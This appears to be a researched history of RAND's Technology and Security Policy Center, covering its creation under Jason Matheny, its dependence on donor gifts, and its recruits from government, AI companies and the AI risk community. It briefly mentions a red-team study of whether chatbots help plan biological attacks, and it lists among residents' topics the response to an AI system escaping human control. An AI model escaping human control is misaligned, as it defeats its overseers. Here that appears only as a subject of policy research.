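# Building RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center After 2022

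## RAND in 2022 and how its research is organized

RAND is a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California, that does most of its work under contract to governments. It has nearly 2,000 employees and studies subjects ranging from nuclear deterrence to health insurance. Jason Matheny, an economist who came from the White House, became its president in July 2022. Under him RAND set up the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) to study advanced artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other technologies that could cause harm on a very large scale. On 1 October 2025 RAND merged TASP with a sister center for biological threats to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST).

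TASP was an unusual center for RAND to build. Most RAND research is client-sponsored and starts when an agency has a question and the money to pay for an answer, but many of the questions Matheny cared about had no obvious client.

### From Project RAND to four federal centers

At the end of the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces wanted to keep some of the scientists who had helped win it. They paid the Douglas Aircraft Company to run a research group called Project RAND, short for "research and development". INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, a history from the professional society for operations research, dates the contract to December 1945, while RAND's *Our History* puts the start in 1946. The group's first assignment was to design a satellite in three weeks. Its report came out in May 1946, more than a decade before Sputnik.

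On 14 May 1948 the group left Douglas and became an independent nonprofit with help from the Ford Foundation (recounted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*). The Air Force contract moved to the nonprofit in November. For its first two decades RAND worked only on military research, though the Air Force gave its researchers considerable freedom. They published on pure geometry, built their own computer and programmed it to play chess. Six of the 20 chapters in the first scholarly book on artificial intelligence, published in 1963, had already appeared as RAND reports. In July 1966 the trustees decided to take on social questions as well, and studies of housing, policing and health care followed.

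The core of RAND's government work is now in four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC is a body that an outside organization runs for a federal agency under a long-term agreement. According to Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers*, the Defense Department has FFRDCs because neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet some of its long-term analytic needs as well. The operator accepts obligations in return, and the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* lists full disclosure of its affairs to the sponsoring agency as one of them.

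Project AIR FORCE grew directly out of Project RAND. The Army's center dates from 1982 and the Defense Department's from 1984. The subjects below come from RAND's descriptions of the centers, and the dollar amounts come from a disclosure RAND (2022) gave to Congress.

| Center | Sponsor | Typical subjects | Contract value, fiscal 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project AIR FORCE | Air Force | Use of air and space power, threats, logistics | $53.4 million |
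| Arroyo Center | Army | Strategy, force design, training, recruiting | $39.9 million |
| National Defense Research Institute | Office of the Secretary of Defense, which shares it with the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps and others | Defense strategy, intelligence, weapons buying, personnel | $67.9 million |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Department of Homeland Security | Disaster preparedness, purchasing, regulation | $64.6 million |

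Together the four contracts came to about $226 million, when RAND's annual revenue was a little over $350 million. That is well over half, though the share is rough because contract values and revenue are not exactly comparable. The Army's figure hardly changed between 2019 and 2021, while Homeland Security's fell from $51 million to $30 million and then more than doubled.

### How an ordinary study runs

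RAND's research typically answers a narrow question for an official who has to make a decision. In 2021, for example, it published a study of whether Army recruits who enlisted on waivers made worse soldiers. The Army requires a waiver for anyone who tests positive for marijuana, and applicants with a history of attention deficit disorder, depression or anxiety may not qualify even for a waiver. The officials responsible for these rules became interested in the question as states legalized marijuana and diagnoses among children rose.

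Every project at the Arroyo Center has at least one sponsor, who is either a general or a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service. According to RAND's annual report on the center's work in 2021, the sponsor helps formulate the project, provides access to data, monitors progress, checks publications for accuracy and is responsible for putting the findings to use. RAND's *About Arroyo* also describes a committee of Army leaders that reviews the annual research plan and approves individual projects. In February 2022 the committee had 27 members, with the Under Secretary of the Army and the Vice Chief of Staff as co-chairs.

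The Air Force chooses its RAND studies on a yearly schedule, described in RAND's *Work with Us*. In January, an Air Force office collects proposed topics from across the department and ranks them. In June, a steering group under the vice chiefs of the Air Force and the Space Force approves the plan, and work begins on 1 October. An officer who cannot wait may propose an add-on project at any time but has to find the money for it, and the center's total research is capped each year.

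An agency signs one long-term contract with RAND and then pays for individual projects under it. The 2021 contract for the National Defense Research Institute was worth up to $417 million and ran to the end of 2025, but the Pentagon committed no funds when it signed, according to GovConWire's *RAND Receives $417M DOD Policy Research Support Contract* (2021). Each contract belongs to a RAND research division, which manages the projects and deals with the client. The Army Research Division houses the Arroyo Center. The National Security Research Division runs the National Defense Research Institute and, outside that contract, works for the State Department, allied governments and foundations, according to RAND's *About NSRD*.

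The researchers, however, belong to departments, which hire and mentor them, while the projects happen in the divisions, as Matheny explained in a 2023 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. The departments group people roughly by training. A RAND list of summer researchers (2026) includes a doctoral student in astronomy who joined the Engineering and Applied Sciences department to work on a project in Project AIR FORCE, and a sociologist in another department who split the summer between the education and health divisions. Study leaders draw their teams from across the departments. Matheny called this an internal labor market, in which people compete to be on teams, and said that your boss on one project may work for you on the next.

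RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) apply when a project starts, while it is under way and when there is a draft to review. RAND's published reports name who funded the work. Most are free on its website, but its classified work goes only to officials with the clearance to read it.

The waiver team used the Army's personnel records and found that recruits with waivers did not always perform worse than similar recruits without them, and sometimes did better. Raising the share of recruits with a history of marijuana use or of the behavioral conditions would change the performance of a year's intake relatively little. A recruit's history best predicted bad outcomes of the same kind. Matheny told Schneider that the sponsor owns the question and "we own the results." By that account, it should make no difference whether a sponsor welcomes findings like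 these.

### Questions without a client

That bargain protects RAND's answers but does little to get a question studied if nobody in government has asked it. RAND's FAQ describes its topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests".

A RAND researcher who wanted to study frontier AI in 2022, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the companies building them, would have needed a general, or someone of that rank, whose job covered the question. Defense clients did ask about AI. One Arroyo project from the same period tested whether cloud computing and machine learning could help the Army make sense of its purchasing records, in a command that had awarded almost 170,000 contracts in a single year. But that project was about how the Army could use a tool. Whether a private company's next model might help someone make a weapon, or how well the company guarded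 it against theft, was not clearly any one general's responsibility.

The Air Force's calendar also slowed work on new topics. A topic inspired by ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, could have been submitted in January 2023, approved in June and started on 1 October, more than six months after the release of its successor model, GPT-4. The add-on route is quicker, but it requires an official who already cares enough about the topic to pay for the work.

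The split between departments and divisions also makes it easy for RAND to move people toward funded work. Matheny gave the example of a labor economist who arrives to study American jobs and drifts into a project on China. The split probably makes it harder to start work on a subject that has no projects yet, because a specialist in it has no teams to join. A department could hire an expert on frontier AI in 2022, but the expert would still have had to find projects. Matheny said that senior people cost a project more, so it usually takes less of their time, which suggests that budgets directly govern what researchers do.

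RAND has two ways around this. The first is to push back on questions that it thinks are badly framed, which Matheny estimated persuades the sponsor perhaps a third of the time. This helps to widen a question, but only after a sponsor has asked one. The second is to use money that no client controls. RAND says that it relies on gifts to take up subjects that its clients may find "too big, too complex, or too new", and it has a modest endowment for similar uses. Some of the gifts are discretionary, so the president may choose their purpose within the terms RAND and the donor have agreed. Matheny's predecessor had already been raising funds partly on this basis. RAND's *Campaign Priorities* promised to direct a portion of the money raised to "discretionary uses".

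Matheny told Schneider that a smaller share of RAND's budget was unconstrained than in its early years, but that the absolute amount was as large, or maybe larger. He credited foundations and some especially ambitious government work for this. He was speaking a year into his presidency, after he had started to change RAND, so his answer is weaker evidence of how constrained RAND was when he arrived.

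### The change of president

On 26 October 2021, RAND announced that Michael Rich, its president since 2011, would retire the following year and stay until a successor was in place (RAND 2021). Rich had joined RAND as a summer intern in 1975. Michael Leiter, the chair of the trustees and a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center, led the search with the help of an outside firm. The trustees chose Matheny. RAND announced his appointment on 7 June 2022, and he started as its sixth president on 5 July. RAND said in the announcement that the committee had reviewed "nearly 200 potential leaders" (RAND 2022), but two months later it gave the number of candidates as more than 200 in a profile, *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (RAND 2022).

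Matheny had begun his career in public health. He was working on HIV prevention in India when he heard that scientists had synthesized the polio virus in a test tube, and it struck him that smallpox, which some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating, might be recreated the same way. He started reading about biotechnology and risk, and wrote unprompted to Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Marshall invited him to visit, which led him into national security. In 2007 Matheny published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, which The Cipher Brief (2022) recommended to its listeners fifteen years later.

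In 2009 he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. He ran its Office of Anticipating Surprise and oversaw a large experiment that pooled the guesses of tens of thousands of ordinary people to forecast world events. He became IARPA's director in 2015. Later he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, a think tank on AI and other new technologies, and in 2021 he joined the White House to lead its policy on technology and national security. While in government, he had also received RAND's work.

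Matheny's interest in catastrophe overlapped with that of the AI risk community, the researchers, funders and organizations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and that gives much weight to catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has paid for a lot of work in this area. It had also backed CSET, and Schneider suggested to Matheny that the foundation had given him a lot of latitude there in the early years.

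RAND's own profile of its new president, published in August 2022, is friendly but specific about his aims. His three priorities were to strengthen democracies in their competition with autocracies, prevent technological disaster, and counter "Truth Decay", RAND's name for the shrinking role of facts in American public life. He wanted RAND to have the depth of expertise on China that it had once had on the Soviet Union. To illustrate the danger from technology, he said that synthesizing a virus from scratch cost $100,000 and developing a vaccine more than $1 billion, a 10,000-to-one advantage for the attacker that nobody knew how to fix. The profile mentioned AI mostly as part of his past, but when he appeared before the House intelligence committee on 28 February 2023, he spoke about both synthetic biology and AI (RAND, 2023).

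When asked what he hoped people would remember him for, he said, half joking, "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". That is one chance in ten billion, which would save less than one life on average among the eight billion people now alive. The ambition is large only if one also counts everyone who might be born later, as his 2007 paper does.

He was more cautious about RAND itself. He told Schneider that an organization with 75 years of history and 2,000 people has to be very careful with structural changes because they take so much effort to undo. He preferred to run many small experiments. By his count, RAND was already running at least a dozen business and operating models in parallel, and he saw plenty of room for more.

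## Deciding where the new center sits and how it is paid for

By January 2024, eighteen months after Matheny arrived, RAND had a new research division called Global and Emerging Risks (GER), with TASP as one of its centers. Creating a division was a large step for Matheny, who worried about how hard structural changes are to undo. He could have put the center inside an existing defense division or set it up outside RAND. RAND has not published how it chose, but most of the considerations are fairly clear from the way it organizes research.

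### Three possible homes

The National Security Research Division would have been the quickest home. It already had a Pentagon contract, staff with security clearances and people to manage reviews, so a center there could have taken on classified work almost at once. A donor could have paid for it, too. RAND's Center for Analysis of U.S. Grand Strategy started with a $2.9 million grant from the Charles Koch Institute, and K. Jack Riley, the division's head, helped explain its purpose when it was announced (RAND, 2020).

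But paying clients come first, so a division head with a large Pentagon contract to deliver will tend to put the best staff on it. The subject also fits badly in a defense division. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, TASP's founding director, gave a Senate subcommittee a list of proposals in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), including two that are not mainly the Pentagon's job. He wanted sellers of synthetic genes to check who their customers were, and independent assessors to examine frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches.

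A separate organization would have had the most freedom to choose its own questions. Matheny had founded something close to one, CSET, at Georgetown. LittleSis' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*, a database entry that reproduces CSET's own description, lists its funders as Open Philanthropy, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the Public Interest Technology University Network. CSET planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing, and it did not need a military sponsor to do so.

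An independent center can hire and publish at its own speed, but it also has to build its own review process, win its own contracts and get its own clearances. Until it does, it depends on whatever its founding donors give. RAND took its Air Force contract along when it left Douglas, but an AI center had no client to take. Matheny had also just taken charge of RAND, and a center somewhere else would not have changed what RAND's own researchers studied.

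Starting a new division was easier than it sounds because RAND's researchers belong to departments, and the division could borrow them from the first day without hiring anyone away from the defense side. It added its own vice president, the same rank Riley held, and its own staff to manage reviews. No single client could set its agenda, but it started without a large standing contract, had to pay for its own managers, and was bound to overlap with older divisions that also worked on technology.

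RAND gave its own reason in a 2024 job advertisement, *Associate Director, Global and Emerging Risks*. It wrote that the challenges the Global and Emerging Risks division (GER) studied were beyond "any one nation, let alone government or department", and that the division would be a "crossroads" for work from across RAND. Two of RAND's older divisions each largely serve one sponsor, the Army and the Department of Homeland Security respectively, so a risk that belongs to no department has no natural place in that arrangement.

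GER's early studies suggest that RAND gave up less than one might think by leaving the defense division. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested whether chatbots helped teams of researchers plan a biological attack on paper. The study required no classified information or clearances, but it did require secure access to AI companies' models. For a report on protecting AI models from theft, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials. For work like this, the companies' cooperation mattered at least as much as a Pentagon contract. The lack of classified evidence did limit the theft report in one respect, because RAND had to take the experts' word that states had used a few of the most advanced methods of attack.

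### When GER and TASP began, and what they were for

RAND does not seem to have announced a founding date for GER or TASP. The earliest firm evidence for both is the report by Mouton and colleagues, which RAND publicized in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), on 25 January 2024. In its acknowledgments, the three researchers thank Alstott as director of RAND's "Center for Technology and Security Policy" and Jim Mitre as vice president for GER.

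The same acknowledgments suggest that the project changed hands while it was under way. A manager from the National Security Research Division gave final approval to the project's first paper, a 2023 description of its method. That division still did a management review of the final report, but GER's quality manager coordinated the last round of review, and Mitre commented on the draft. RAND's catalog lists the report under both GER and a program of the National Security Research Division. GER was therefore most likely founded in 2023, probably toward the end of the year.

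TASP may be a little older. When Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, he introduced himself only as a senior information scientist at RAND, and his written statement mentions no center or division. A year later, Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent RAND a letter with a footnote that lists Alstott as center director at that hearing (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The hearing record may have included a title that Alstott left out of his statement, or Cruz's staff may have used his job title from 2024. The testimony is weak evidence that the center did not exist yet, since witnesses often give only their rank.

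Anyone searching for the center's work has to try two names. Mouton and colleagues called it the "Center for Technology and Security Policy". The organizers of a conference in Singapore still used that name in April 2025, followed by the acronym TASP, in SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025). RAND used "Technology and Security Policy Center" in its job advertisements and in the catalog record of a paper by Pokhriyal, Najera and colleagues. The acronym fits the second name better, which may be why that name prevailed.

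The people in charge knew government well. Mitre, a specialist in defense policy, ran GER before RAND (2026) promoted him to chief research officer. Alstott, like Matheny, had worked at IARPA, the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. At IARPA, Alstott managed programs on AI, biosecurity and forecasting.

RAND set out TASP's mission in the spring of 2024 in a job advertisement for the center's second-in-command, *Associate Director, Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP)*. The center was to analyze how "high-consequence, dual-use technologies" affect global competition and security, and to develop policies and technical solutions that would make the United States, its allies and the world more competitive and secure. Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses, and RAND's examples were AI and biotechnology. A reader who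 knew only the center's donors might have expected a mission about catastrophe alone, without the emphasis on American competitiveness.

The advertisement also shows how differently TASP worked from the Army. The associate director would help write the research agenda, start projects that fitted it and choose their leaders. The associate director would also review everything the center produced, together with GER's quality manager. The post lasted three years, but its holder would keep a regular job as a RAND researcher afterwards. That is an advantage over a separate organization, where a manager whose center loses its funding usually loses the job too.

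GER's other initial center was the Meselson Center, which Sella Nevo directed, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. RAND described it in May 2024 as "dedicated to reducing risks from biological threats and emerging technologies". It combined policy and technical research to help governments prevent large-scale catastrophes, prepare for them and limit the damage.

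The two centers overlapped from the start. TASP's mission included biotechnology and the Meselson Center's included emerging technologies, so either could claim almost any topic where the two fields met. The report on protecting AI models from theft came from the Meselson Center, although it isn't specifically about biology, and Alstott was one of its five RAND authors. The study of biological attacks was part of a group of projects that Alstott oversaw. In practice, the centers seem to have differed in emphasis. When RAND merged them in October 2025, it described TASP's subject as the effect of such technologies on competition and threats, and the Meselson Center's as reducing the risks.

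### The gifts

Neither center could have started this way on client money alone. Discretionary gifts made much of the work possible.

An ordinary grant is much narrower. In 2014 Vermont passed a law that required a report on legalizing marijuana but set aside no money for it. The state found $20,000, but the RAND researcher Beau Kilmer thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, paid the remaining $103,000, knowing exactly which question the study was meant to answer. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains the reasoning over several pages, including a worry that RAND's rates were "fairly high".

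In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He assigned it to two new initiatives: a technology policy training program, which became the center's fellowship, and a fund for research that policymakers would need on emerging technology and security. The foundation said it was impressed by Matheny's work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and thought RAND was in a good position to use the money.

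More gifts followed, all on the same terms. The amounts and dates come from Open Philanthropy's pages, including *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, and from Good Ventures' matching records, including *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

| Date | Amount | What Matheny assigned it to |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training program and research fund |
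| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program and research fund |
| 2024, probably July | $5 million | "Emerging technology initiatives" |
| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP |
| August 2024 | $3.4 million over two years | A forecasting platform |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

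Only one of these seven gifts, the $6 million described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, names the center. Some of the remaining money certainly reached TASP through the training program, and some certainly did not, since it went to the graduate school and to work on China. The gifts total $35.4 million. TASP's share is more than $6 million, possibly much more, but nobody outside RAND can narrow it down much further.

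Open Philanthropy recommended a separate gift of $14 million, again to be spent at Matheny's discretion, for research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and for bringing new people into the field. A later version of the record gives the amount as $16.5 million. Either amount is larger than any gift in the table. The purpose closely matches the Meselson Center's work, but the foundation did not name the center.

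RAND advertised salaries of $115,400 to $190,000 for a full researcher in 2024. At the middle of that range, $6 million would pay 39 researchers for a year, or considerably fewer after benefits and overheads. This is a modest sum for RAND, but a new center can do a lot with it.

Gifts also let the center work faster. On the Air Force's calendar, a study prompted by ChatGPT would have been just starting in October 2023. By then, RAND had already tested that summer's chatbots on its biological attack scenarios, in an exercise that gave each team seven weeks. It published the final report by late January 2024. RAND paid for the work with gifts and its own operating income, so no agency had to approve it first.

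The training program and the research fund had money in April 2023, at least five months before any sign of a named center. RAND appears to have started with people and projects and built the organization around them, which fits Matheny's liking for small experiments. If the fund had produced nothing useful, he would have had much less to undo than if he had set up a center first.

### What RAND's revenue shows

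RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million in fiscal 2025, broken down by type of funder. Gifts made up $91.4 million, or about 19%, with $59.2 million from contributions and $32.2 million from foundations. The Office of the Secretary of War (formerly the Secretary of Defense) and other national security agencies paid $82.1 million, the Air Force $55.7 million and the Army $47.1 million. Together they paid $184.9 million, about 39% of the total. Including Homeland Security's $58.3 million raises the share to about 52%.

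RAND as a whole does not depend on donors, since it would have kept four-fifths of its revenue that year if every donor and foundation had stopped giving. Gifts are still almost half the size of the defense lines, which is enough to support a lot of work that no client has asked for.

These shares are of very little use for working out how TASP is funded, however, because RAND does not report separate budgets for its centers or for GER. The $91.4 million covers every subject RAND studies, and its funders that year included the Gates Foundation, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Walton Family Foundation, which focus mostly on health and education. RAND lists everyone who gave at least $100,000 but not how much they gave. It lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the adviser on an unrestricted gift made through another charity, the National Philanthropic Trust. It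 also lists the trust among donors who gave for a specific purpose, but names no adviser there.

There are also accounting problems. A gift for two years of work may count as revenue in the year it arrives. RAND also calculates its revenue "net of subcontracts and RAND-initiated research" but does not explain how it treats projects that it starts itself with a donor's money. Much of TASP's work was of this kind.

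A center can therefore depend almost entirely on gifts even if the organization around it hardly does. TASP was probably in that position, and RAND still says that donors support much of the research at the successor center. The gifts also create a risk for the rest of RAND. If a quarrel over a donor damaged RAND's reputation for independence, it would put the defense and homeland security work at risk, and that work is worth far more than the gifts.

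### Isolation and dependence on one donor

A new division can drift away from the organization around it. Its staff hire people like themselves, review one another's work and talk mainly to their funders, until the center is effectively a separate think tank within RAND. The warning signs an outsider could find in its reports would be author lists with nobody from the older research groups, reviewers who all come from inside the division, and funding statements that never mention a government agency.

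The first evidence on authors and reviewers was good. The study of biological attacks used 45 researchers to play the attackers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. Three leaders of a program in the National Security Research Division reviewed it or oversaw the review. But the project had started under that division's review, so we can learn little from it about how GER would behave once it was on its own. The evidence on funding was less encouraging. Gifts alone funded the report on protecting AI models, which came out four months later. That is reasonable for a center in its first year or two, but would be more worrying if it were still true of most reports after five.

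Dependence on one donor is harder for outsiders to see. Readers of RAND's Army studies know that the Army paid for them, but the funding statement in the report on protecting AI models lists only "gifts from RAND supporters". Readers would have to search the foundation's grant records to guess who those supporters were, and even then they could not match a gift to a report.

RAND now thanks 19 philanthropic supporters of its GER division, but several are connected. Moskovitz and Tuna largely fund both Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, which are listed separately. Several others, including Longview, Founders Pledge and Effektiv Spenden, have close ties to effective altruism. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*, an unofficial compilation of grants, records about $1 million given directly to TASP in 2025 by a second donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder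 of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk. His support would help if Coefficient Giving ran short of money, but much less if the whole group of donors changed its priorities.

Putting the two centers in one division did not spread the risk either, because Open Philanthropy supported both their fields. The new division protected TASP from the Pentagon's priorities but did little to protect it from Open Philanthropy's.

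Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (December 2023) reported that some RAND employees feared their institution was being used to insert effective altruism's ideas into policy. In a September 2024 letter, Cruz put the foundation's support in the previous year at $16 million, which equals the April and October gifts combined and excludes biosecurity funding.

The best test of whether the money influenced the research is whether the center publishes findings its donors and leaders would rather not hear, and TASP has done so at least once. Alstott told the Senate in September 2023 that AI models could already help terrorists and others outside government carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Four months later, Mouton and colleagues reported no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams with a chatbot and those of teams with only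 the internet. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a chatbot can help someone without adding much to what a search engine offers. With only 15 teams, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Still, publishing the result strongly suggests that the center does not exist to supply its donor with alarming findings.

Another weakness is that Open Philanthropy gave the money for Matheny to spend and cited his career as a reason. A center that relies on such gifts depends on one foundation's trust in one person, and that trust may not pass to RAND's next president. Gifts made because of the center's own record would be a sign of a safer position. The August 2024 gift was at most a first step toward that, since it was the first to name TASP in its title but Matheny still decided how to spend it.

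## Recruiting from government, AI companies and the AI risk community

Donations let RAND hire for the new center before any agency had asked for its work, but qualified researchers were hard to find. The center needed people who understood both how companies train and secure frontier models and how federal agencies make decisions. In 2022 only a handful of companies were building such models, and few people had experience inside both those companies and government.

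AI companies also wanted the same people. OpenAI has advertised for a senior technical adviser on national security who could help governments prepare for more capable AI and represent the company to national AI institutes. It has also advertised for someone to write the rules for how its models respond to questions about pathogens and chemical synthesis. A good candidate for either job would have suited GER. Frontier AI companies generally pay far more than a nonprofit can, often partly in shares. RAND offered TASP research residents up to $246,600 in 2025, and it considers "internal equity" when it sets an offer, which makes it hard to pay one recruit far more than colleagues at the same level.

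RAND could offer influence instead. Matheny told Schneider that many people who leave universities for RAND want to affect an important decision and are tired of writing for journals. TASP also promoted itself as a route to other jobs. It told applicants that its alumni had gone on to the National Security Council, the Defense Department, Congress, and the British and European AI offices. Others had gone to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which RAND could not outbid for staff.

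RAND asked residents for some familiarity with advances in AI and expertise in some of the center's topics, or the ability to develop them quickly. It did not require experience in government or at a frontier AI company. In practice, it hired people who knew either AI or policy and had them work together.

### Three sources of staff

Jeff Alstott came to RAND from government. He has a Cambridge doctorate on complex networks and has published on subjects including animal behavior and computational neuroscience. In the intelligence community, he helped lead working groups on how to collect and analyze intelligence about AI. He was later a director for technology on the National Security Council staff, and at the White House science office he worked on international competition over technology and its dangers. By April 2025, according to SCAI, he was working on a technology forecasting program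 at the National Science Foundation alongside his RAND post. His biography lists five universities and the World Bank but no AI company.

Steph Guerra, a biologist, advised the White House science office on biosecurity, according to NCMBC's *Bio*. Before that, she held a science policy fellowship at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Aspen Security Forum's *Steph Guerra* lists her as a senior research resident at RAND, and she now heads the successor center's work on AI and biology. Other government recruits had worked in operations. Before RAND, Steven Comer spent 12 years on US government cyber operations, eight of them as an Air Force officer, according to RAND's *Steven F. Comer*. Kyle Kilian, a senior technical analyst, spent 15 years in the Defense Department and the intelligence community and deployed several times as an analyst supporting special operations, according to his RAND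 biography.

Sella Nevo, who ran the Meselson Center rather than TASP, came from Google, but not from the part that builds frontier models. Nevo and Aliment (2019), *A Summary of the Google Flood Forecasting Meets Machine Learning Workshop*, lists him as a senior software engineer there in March 2019. He led a Google Research group whose system sends flood warnings around the world. He also co-founded a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, and joined the advisory board of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (edX's *Sella Nevo*). Those interests put him closer to the AI risk community than his employer would suggest.

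Bilva Chandra is the clearest case of a recruit from a frontier lab. She worked at OpenAI on the safety of its image generator, DALL-E, and before or after that on LinkedIn's cyber threat team. In April 2024 RAND published a paper on AI and disinformation that she wrote with RAND researcher Todd Helmus. She also led work on synthetic media at the US AI Safety Institute, the government body for testing AI models, probably after her time at RAND, since the institute was only a few months old when the paper came out. She is now at Google DeepMind. Her International Journalism Festival biography, *Bilva Chandra*, does not mention RAND.

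Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. In a September 2024 letter, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee described her as an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND. The letter gives no start date for the RAND post, so she may have held both positions at once. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, is an adviser to RAND but not an employee, according to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*.

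Lennart Heim came to RAND from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in the AI risk community. He led its work on "compute", the chips and computing power that companies need to train AI models (Lawfare's *Lennart Heim*). Compute interests governments because they can restrict the sale of chips much more easily than the spread of ideas. At RAND he led TASP's research on the same subject and taught at RAND's graduate school (Just Security's *Lennart Heim*). He explained in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that export controls are aimed at data center chips, and that the chips in tanks are closer to those in a washing machine. An official drafting the controls would need to know this, and few people could explain both the technical and the policy side.

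Anjay Friedman worked at Constellation and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, before joining RAND. His work there has included AI security, emergency response and ways to verify international agreements on AI, according to MATS's *Anjay Friedman*.

Barbara Del Castello came from outside these groups. She studies biosecurity at RAND, has a doctorate in genetics, and worked on science policy for the United Nations either before joining RAND or while there (RAND).

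| Person | Came from | Earlier post | Job at RAND | Next post, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Alstott | Government | IARPA, National Security Council, White House science office | Founding director of TASP | |
| Steph Guerra | Government | White House science office, Veterans Affairs | Senior research resident | Head of AI and biology work at CAST |
| Steven Comer | Government | Air Force and other cyber operations | Senior AI security resident | |
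| Kyle Kilian | Government | Defense Department and intelligence | Senior technical analyst | |
| Sella Nevo | Technology company | Google, flood forecasting | Director of the Meselson Center | Director of CAST |
| Bilva Chandra | AI company | OpenAI, image safety | Co-author of a 2024 paper | US AI Safety Institute, then Google DeepMind |
| Tasha McCauley | AI company's board | OpenAI director until November 2023 | Adjunct senior management scientist | |
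| Lennart Heim | AI risk community | Centre for the Governance of AI | Led TASP's compute research | |
| Anjay Friedman | AI risk community | Redwood Research, Constellation | Researcher | |
| Barbara Del Castello | Science | Genetics, UN science policy | Associate biological scientist | |

The table omits Bill Zito, CAST's associate director and head of AI policy, and Erich Devendorf, its head of AI security. RAND's *Staff* gives only their titles, which is not enough to place them in a group.

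### How many came from the frontier labs

Most of the ten people in the table came from outside AI companies. Four came from government, two from research organizations in the AI risk community and one from science. The other three had ties to AI companies, but only Chandra had been an employee of a company building frontier AI and had worked on its models. Nevo had worked on flood forecasting, and McCauley, whom the Senate letter cited as one of RAND's "personal and financial connections" to AI companies, had a board seat.

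The evidence for TASP itself is thinner. Only Alstott and Heim have biographies that place them there, and neither came from a lab. The others worked at the Meselson Center or at CAST, or have biographies that mention only RAND. Jim Mitre, the head of the division above both centers, previously ran the defense policy program in RAND's National Security Research Division, according to RAND.

The table covers ten people with public biographies, who are not a random sample of the staff. It may undercount people from government, because former intelligence staff often publish very little about themselves. It may also undercount people from AI labs, because a career summary can easily omit a short stay at RAND, as Chandra's biography shows. Still, the count would have to be badly wrong for most of the staff to have come from labs.

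In its job advertisements, RAND treated work at a frontier AI company as a bonus for TASP's junior associates, research scientists and policy residents. Even for the leader of CAST's AI security portfolio, who would manage 15 to 30 people, RAND listed leadership experience at a frontier lab among the "nice to haves", while requiring experience in AI security, cybersecurity or a related field.

The evidence is better for movement from TASP to AI companies, since TASP itself named three frontier companies among its alumni's employers. RAND has not published how many people went to each, and the alumni probably include former fellows, who were not staff.

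### What kinds of job RAND offered

RAND's careers brochure lists the ordinary research jobs, including full-time researchers, project analysts, research assistants and programmers. Permanent staff can move to another division when a project ends, which makes them the best choice for leading a team and retaining what a center learned in earlier years. But they need a steady supply of projects, mostly for clients. A RAND advertisement for a China researcher, reposted in Andrew Erickson's *Apply Now! RAND Seeks China Researcher & Analyst*, described the job as advising defense organizations, allies and foundations.

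An adjunct usually works for RAND part-time while keeping another main job. This lets RAND cheaply get advice from people who would never join full-time, but they give RAND only a little of their attention and keep their outside interests.

TASP relied heavily on fixed-term posts. In July 2025 RAND advertised for AI Policy Research Residents on a website for people with security clearances. Most would join one of two teams. One advised American and European officials on AI policy, sometimes at short notice. The other studied how artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work, would affect relations between states. Residents could work on subjects including administrative law, energy supply, China's AI industry and plans for responding to an AI system that had escaped human control.

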